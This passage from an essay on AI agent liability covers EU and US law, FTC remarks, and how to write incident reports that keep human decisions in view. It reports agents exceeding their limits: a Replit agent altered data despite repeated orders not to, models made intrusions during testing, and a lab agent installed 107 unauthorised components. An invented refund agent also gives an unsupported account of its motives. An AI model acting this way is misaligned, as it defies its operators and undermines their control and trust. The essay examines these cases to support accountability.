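- *Several companies.* A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another company built it. The developer of the language model inside would probably count as the manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, their liability is joint and several, so the family can claim the full amount from either.
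- *Missing logs.* The family has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once it has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- *Technical complexity.* If the proof is excessively difficult, the family may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.
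- *Small print.* A company can't use its contract to escape this liability towards the injured person.

The family's own fault can still reduce the award, for example if a parent switched off every safeguard, but a stranger's contribution to the harm can't. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence resembles the responsibility gap, but it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company knew. A developer that had published a warning about its model's behaviour would struggle to use it. The directive also lets countries limit the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it.

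Manufacturers are easier to hold liable under the directive than deployers. Januschewsky thinks that a tax adviser does not become a manufacturer by drafting letters with ChatGPT, which seems right. But the definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a company that builds and uses its own agent may qualify. The directive does not cover free, open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. Someone harmed by an agent running on a volunteer's project might therefore have no claim against the volunteer.

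Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that the European debate now extends to harm that agents cause during testing, before they go on sale. A manufacturer isn't liable under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive therefore probably wouldn't cover harm caused by an unreleased research model like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, even if the victim had been a private person.

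The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue over careless conduct, but withdrew the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split in the European Parliament over bringing such rules back. One Green member said that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Product liability already covers an exploding charger, though she has a point about innovation as an excuse. Businesses that lose data, and people harmed when a deployer is careless with a product that works as designed, have to rely on each country's ordinary law.

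### Ferguson, the FTC and audit trails

The White House prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules for AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing law covers rogue agents and that members of Congress are drafting bills.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he criticised anthropomorphising AI agents as an attempt to protect companies from liability. He said that when somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls this the clearest statement on the subject from anyone in the administration.

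The comparison with a tool works well for an agent that does what it is told. It is weaker for the Replit agent, which changed data after being told eleven times not to. Ferguson's conclusion may still be right in such cases, but for a different reason. Someone who gives an unreliable tool access to valuable records should be held responsible for that choice.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies now face a "de facto federal standard" and will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and what limits applied. One sentence at a conference is weak evidence of a standard, but companies would be wise to keep such logs, which would resolve several of the control questions. An audit trail can show that an engineer's role had broad permissions, but it may not show who should have narrowed them or what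 the product's designers knew.

An FTC chairman's remarks don't bind courts, and the commission's own position can change quickly. In 2024 it issued an order penalising Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented, arguing that the FTC shouldn't punish a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the commission had cancelled the order.

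His dissent also shows that the tool comparison doesn't settle when a developer is liable. If whoever uses the tool is responsible, then OpenAI is responsible when it runs its own agents in a test. But when a customer runs the agent, the same reasoning could protect the company that made it. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports that his September remarks included a warning to businesses that use agents. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that he also suggested then that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in security tests that lead to real hacks.

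Five days after the event, a senior FTC official said that the commission planned to demand information and testimony from executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, among others. The Milwaukee Sun calls the investigation the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue agents. It is likely to matter more than the speech, because the FTC can compel companies to produce records that outside investigators could only request. But the inquiry doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, or that every organization named in it built the agent involved. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had used METR to investigate their incidents.

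### Why hacking laws fit agents badly

In the same week, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ohm agrees an agent's actions are not independent of its creators. The difficulty is proving intent, because the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation.

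If an agent breaks into another company's server while doing an innocent task, the agent can't have the intent that the hacking statute requires, because it isn't a person. The user intended the task but not the break-in, and the developer intended neither. A prosecutor can't simply combine the developer's knowledge that agents sometimes do this with the agent's act. The statute punishes people who recklessly damage a computer, but only if they accessed it intentionally. It therefore works against someone who orders an agent to attack a bank, but is hard to use against someone who carelessly releases an agent that does so.

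Ferguson and Ohm can both be right, because they were talking about different laws. Neither negligence nor the FTC's power over unfair practices requires intent to harm, though the FTC's power depends on substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. So an agent's break-in may leave its developer owing money without making anyone a criminal. Some people will find that too lenient when a company had plenty of warning. Congress could extend the hacking laws to cover recklessness about what an agent might access, but a badly drafted version could also criminalize responsible testing by researchers.

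In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) similarly thinks that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions begin when delegation turns into loss of control.

### Why "the company" is not specific enough

People who object to blaming the agent often ask for "the company" to be held liable. Four companies had a part in the PocketOS deletion, and each could agree that a company should be liable but say it should be one of the others. In the mock-juror study, one company both developed and deployed the AI, which made the jurors' job easier than a real court's. The table lists the main grounds on which each party might face a claim, and how it might respond.

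| Party | What a claimant might argue | How the party might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It trained or released the model carelessly; in the EU, the model was a defective component | The product's design caused the failure, or nobody could have foreseen the behaviour |
| Product builder | It designed the product without adequate safeguards; in the EU, the product was defective, whoever was at fault | The deployer switched the safeguards off or ignored a warning |
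| Deployer | It gave the agent unnecessary permissions, or broke a promise to its customers | It relied on what the builder told it about the product |
| User | They gave careless instructions or approved a dangerous command | They did what their employer asked, and could not have known what the command would do |

A service provider like Railway doesn't fit any of these rows, although a claimant could argue that it designed its own system carelessly. The user is often an employee, and employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. This protects the shop's employee from most claims by customers, but the shop could still dismiss them.

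Liability depends as much on the claimant's relationship with each party as on that party's share of control. When a shop's agent harms a customer, the customer has a contract with the shop, so the shop is the obvious party to pursue, even if the agent's builder made the worse mistake. The shop can then try to recover its loss from the builder, subject to any limits on liability it accepted when it signed up. It may have no contract with the model developer. A small deployer can therefore bear most of the loss because of the terms it agreed to, even if it had little control.

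Suppose a court finds that the shop's agent had an administrator's account because the builder's setup page offered no narrower option, and that the model's developer had warned builders to provide one. "The company is liable" could then mean the shop, the builder or the developer. If a report names the shop, its customers know whom to sue. If it also names the builder's setup page, the shop knows where to send its own claim, and every other shop with the same product knows what to check.

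## Writing an incident report that keeps human decisions in view

A report can include the builder's setup page only if its writer keeps investigating after finding the agent's mistake. Aviation researchers learned to do this with pilots. In the 1940s Paul Fitts, who helped found the study of human factors in aviation, reviewed 460 cases of "pilot error". As *The New View of Human Error* recounts, many of the pilots had confused the flap and landing gear handles, typically raising the gear after landing. The handles were close together and looked and felt much the same, so a warning to be careful would have left the next pilot with the same problem.

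### "Human error" and "agent error" as starting points

Dekker concludes in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* that human error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere, so an inquiry should start with it and not end there. One of his examples is ValuJet Flight 592, which crashed after leaving Miami because oxygen generators in its cargo hold had caught fire. Prosecutors charged a contractor's mechanics, who had loaded the generators without shipping caps. An inquiry that stopped at the mechanics would have missed that their work card required them to cap any generator that was not "expended", while the ones they were removing were "expired", and that no shipping caps were available in Miami.

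Woods and Cook (1999), in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, explain why inquiries stop too soon. The search for a cause typically ends at the person or group closest to the accident who could, in hindsight, have acted differently. They call this position the *sharp end*. The managers, regulators and suppliers who control the resources and constraints are at the *blunt end*. Cook, Woods and Miller (1997), in *A Tale of Two Stories*, call the easy account with one person or one cause the "first story".

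An AI agent is usually at the sharp end, so "agent error" should start an inquiry, just as "human error" should. Saying that the agent "hallucinated" or was "over-eager" explains little more. Dekker makes the same complaint about "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness", which he considers newer names for human error. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) classifies an agent's mistakes, for example as failures of observation or decision-making, but traces them to the agent's training and design, and to the task, tools and information it received.

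The comparison with pilots has a limit. Dekker assumes that people do what seems reasonable given their tools, knowledge and pressures, but a model's learned behaviour may not be reasonable in that sense. Replacing a model is also sometimes a sensible fix, even though Dekker is probably right to reject the theory that "rogue pilots" are bad apples in a basically safe system.

He also warns that moving the blame from an operator to a supervisor explains nothing. A report that replaces "the agent went rogue" with "the manager was careless" still has to explain why the manager's decision seemed reasonable at the time. Hindsight makes this difficult. In the experiments that Woods and Cook describe, people judged the same behaviour more harshly when they knew it had ended badly, even after being warned about this bias. Writers should therefore rely on documents from before the failure to establish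 what people knew.

### An invented example: 312 wrong refunds

Suppose the online shop also has a support agent that can issue refunds. One weekend a courier runs late, and about 2,400 customers ask where their $180 coffee grinders are. The shop refunds lost parcels but not late ones. The agent follows this policy in most conversations but wrongly refunds 312 customers, which costs the shop $56,160. The table shows what a short report on this invented failure might contain.

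| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timeline | 3 March: the agent receives refund access. 12 May: the shop adds its refund instruction. Friday, 18:40: the courier announces delays. Friday, 19:05, to Monday, 08:30: 312 wrong refunds. Monday, 08:50: IT removes the access. |
| Permissions | The agent can refund any order in full, with no limit on the total. The head of support asked for this access and the IT manager granted it. Nobody has reviewed it since. |
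| Instructions, word for word | "Refund the customer if a parcel is lost. Don't make people ask twice." The support team's leader wrote this. |
| Product defaults | The fields for a total cap and an approval threshold start out blank, and blank means no limit. The shop left them blank. |
| The model's behaviour | It treated late parcels as lost in 13% of conversations, and in 27 of 200 later tests with invented customers. |
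| The agent's statements | Output, in reply to "Why did you do this?": "I panicked when customers got angry." Nothing in the logs supports this. |
| Fixes | Cap refunds at $2,000 until a person resets the total: J. Petrie, by Tuesday. Require human approval above $100: M. Sandoval, by Friday. Ask the builder to change the blank defaults: T. Lund, by Friday. |

### How to fill in each part

The timeline should start with the human decisions, in this case in March, rather than with the first wrong refund. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) shows how much the starting point matters. An agent at a university lab installed 107 unauthorised software components within twelve minutes. Just before, the lab's principal investigator had sent it a social media thread about a software tool and then written "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent replied "with your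 approval, I will proceed to install" and began at once. If the timeline started with these messages, the installation might look like a simple misunderstanding. Cuadros and Maiga start six hours earlier, when a second agent passed on the investigator's decision not to install the tool and the first agent acknowledged it.

Each entry needs a source, preferably one that the agent could not have altered. The shop could use the payment company's records. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking an agent's record of its work against logs that separate programs capture. In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts about reporting security incidents, point out that different systems' clocks may show different times. Investigators also need to collect logs quickly, because companies delete them. Ezell and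 colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

Even complete logs may not show why a failure happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which automated methods searched the logs of failed runs by groups of agents. The best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases but found the decisive step in only 14.2%. A report writer can use AI to search a long log, but a person should check any conclusion about causes.

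For each permission, the report should name who granted it, when and for what purpose. Sometimes nobody granted a permission separately because the agent inherited it from someone's account. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance specialists and found that companies' agents usually run with the access of whoever created them. For an inherited permission, the entry should say something like "inherited from the head of support's account" and name whoever allowed agents to inherit access. If the writer can't find out who granted a permission, the report should list "unknown" as a finding, and someone should be assigned to resolve it.

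Companies can make this part much easier by keeping records before anything goes wrong. For tests of AI models, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends one authorisation record that lists the agent's objective, tools, credentials, stop conditions and the people responsible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also suggests checking whether someone can trace a single action from the permission that enabled it to whoever can order a remedy. In the refund example, someone would need to be able to pick any refund and find both the March decision and the person who can reverse the payment.

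Writers should quote the instructions because a paraphrase can hide the problem. The lab had told its agent to "ask first" about anything uncertain, but had also told it, "Be resourceful before asking. Try to figure it out." Summarizing these as instructions to ask first would have hidden the conflict. The shop's "Don't make people ask twice" may have had a similar effect to the lab's "Be resourceful before asking." Writers can remove passwords and customers' details, as long as they mark the omissions.

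Product defaults belong in the report even if nobody at the shop looked at them. The builder decided that a blank field would mean no limit, and the shop accepted that decision, perhaps without knowing it. Developers revise their documentation, so the writer should save the version that applied on the day of the incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend linking to archived pages for this reason.

The report should describe the model's behaviour in a separate section, so that it neither replaces the account of human decisions nor gets lost in it. This section should give the exact model version and any results from a substitution test. It should present the agent's later explanations as output, next to the question that prompted them, because a confession is weak evidence. Cuadros and Maiga handle this well by basing their timeline on logs and treating the agent's account of its reasons as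 a "retrospective self-report".

Each fix needs one named owner, a deadline and a result that someone else can check. "Improve refund safety" has none of these. A colleague can test a result like "The agent cannot refund more than $2,000 until a person resets the total" in a few minutes.

### Why the conditions don't add up to 100%

The shop's owner may want to know how much of the loss was the model's fault. The report's writer might try to answer by working out how much money each change would have saved.

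| If this had been different | Remaining loss | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A $2,000 cap on total refunds | $1,980 (11 refunds) | 96% |
| Human approval above $100 | $0, if the reviewer refused every wrong refund | 100% |
| A model that made the mistake a tenth as often | About $5,600 (31 refunds) | 90% |

The percentages add up to 286% because each change would have prevented most of the same loss, so the calculation counts the same dollars up to three times. Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that because an accident needs several failures at once, naming one "root cause" reflects a need to blame somebody, not a technical understanding of the failure. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) brought this argument to software engineers.

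If the figures are scaled down to add up to 100%, each share depends on how many conditions the writer lists, as with the rows of the PocketOS table. With three conditions, the model gets 31%, the missing approval step 35% and the missing cap 34%. If the writer adds a fourth because a clearer instruction would also have prevented every wrong refund, the model's share falls to 23%, although the model did the same thing.

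A court may still have to divide fault into percentages, as the mock jurors did. Those percentages are judgments about how well each party behaved, and nobody can calculate them from the money each change would have saved. The report can help by stating, for each change, who could have made it, what it would have cost, and how much money would still have been lost.

The remaining losses also help in choosing fixes. With the cap, the existing model would have lost the shop $1,980, about a third of what the much better model would have lost without one. Human approval has the lowest estimated loss, but reviewing 312 requests at three minutes each would take more than 15 hours. A reviewer might notice the pattern after ten requests or start approving everything. The shop should probably have both the cap and the approval step.

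### Blameless post-mortems and the worry that they excuse companies

Software companies call a written account of a failure a *post-mortem*. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a *blameless* post-mortem identifies the causes "without indicting any individual or team". Its writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They avoid blame because people who expect punishment will hide problems.

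In a companion chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, Google describes an automated system that erased the disks of old machines before the company retired them. Engineers restarted a job that had partly failed. By then the list of machines to erase was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it erased every machine of that type worldwide. Google spent several weeks adding checks to the automation, and these greatly reduced the damage from a similar failure three years later.

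Google also gives an example of a bad post-mortem, in which one proposed fix is to "make humans less error-prone". The equivalent for AI agents is "Tell the agent to be more careful", which would probably be just as ineffective.

An incident report can record who decided what without blaming individuals. For example, it can state that the head of support asked for refund access with no limit, without calling that person careless. A critic might reasonably worry that a blameless report lets the company avoid responsibility, but a record of decisions gives customers, insurers and courts what they need to reach their own verdict.

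This goes further than Google's advice. Google praises a post-mortem for focusing on what went wrong rather than who caused it, and a writer who followed that literally might leave out who granted a permission. But Google does want every fix to have a named owner, because "declaring official ownership results in accountability". A good compromise is to identify the people who made past decisions by role and the owners of fixes by name.

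Colleagues assume good intentions as a working rule, not as a finding. The assumption shouldn't protect somebody who falsified a log, and a company can't apply it to itself when it answers to the people it has harmed. Because an agent has no job to lose, the report can describe its behaviour as bluntly as the evidence allows.

Accident investigators have a formal version of the blameless approach called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), which looks for failures of control. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster among the cases studied with it. *AUDITA* (2026) argues that the same evidence can support both a blame-free analysis and the account of "who and how much" that liability and insurance require. That seems right for logs and permissions, but it is harder for interviews, because employees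 may say less if they think a court will read their answers. Dekker goes further, calling it an illusion that people can punish and learn at the same time. A company can reduce the problem by relying on records where possible, but it probably can't remove it.

### Signs that a report has failed

Three signs are easy to check:

- *Every fix concerns the model.* The next model will have the same access and the same defaults.
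- *No permission has an owner.* Readers learn what the agent could do, but not who decided that it should be able to.
- *One engineer is the cause.* The report has replaced one moral crumple zone with another.

Woods and Cook also suggest checking whether the writer proposes changes only for other people. Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion does badly on this test.

Anthropic's July report on its models' three intrusions shows neither the first sign nor the third. It covers the models' behaviour in a separate section, and the fixes cover the test environment, monitoring and work with outside companies as well as more training. Anthropic refers to blameless post-mortems but still writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

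The report is weaker on permissions. Anthropic never says who was supposed to close the internet connection or check that it was closed. By accepting all the responsibility, Anthropic is generous to Irregular but leaves other companies unable to tell which step to check in their own arrangements. Anthropic also paraphrases the instructions it gave the models. It doesn't say who is responsible for each fix, and several fixes are as vague as "improving our investigation tooling". There may be good reasons to leave employees' names out of a public report, but Anthropic could still give roles and deadlines.

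Cuadros and Maiga also avoid the first and third signs in their report. They separate the conditions that made the failure possible from the forwarded thread that preceded it, and they recommend limits that software enforces. They also admit that the lab's checks missed most of the damage at first. The second agent found one unauthorised package after 18 hours, but only a later forensic review found the 107 components.

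The paper calls the failure a "directive weighting error", which could easily become another name for agent error, but it quotes the instructions so readers can judge for themselves. Its case study lists the agent's access to the command line and to administrator commands, but not who granted either. The paper presents its remedies as lessons for agent design, which suits a research paper. The lab itself would also need to record who will remove the administrator access, and by when.
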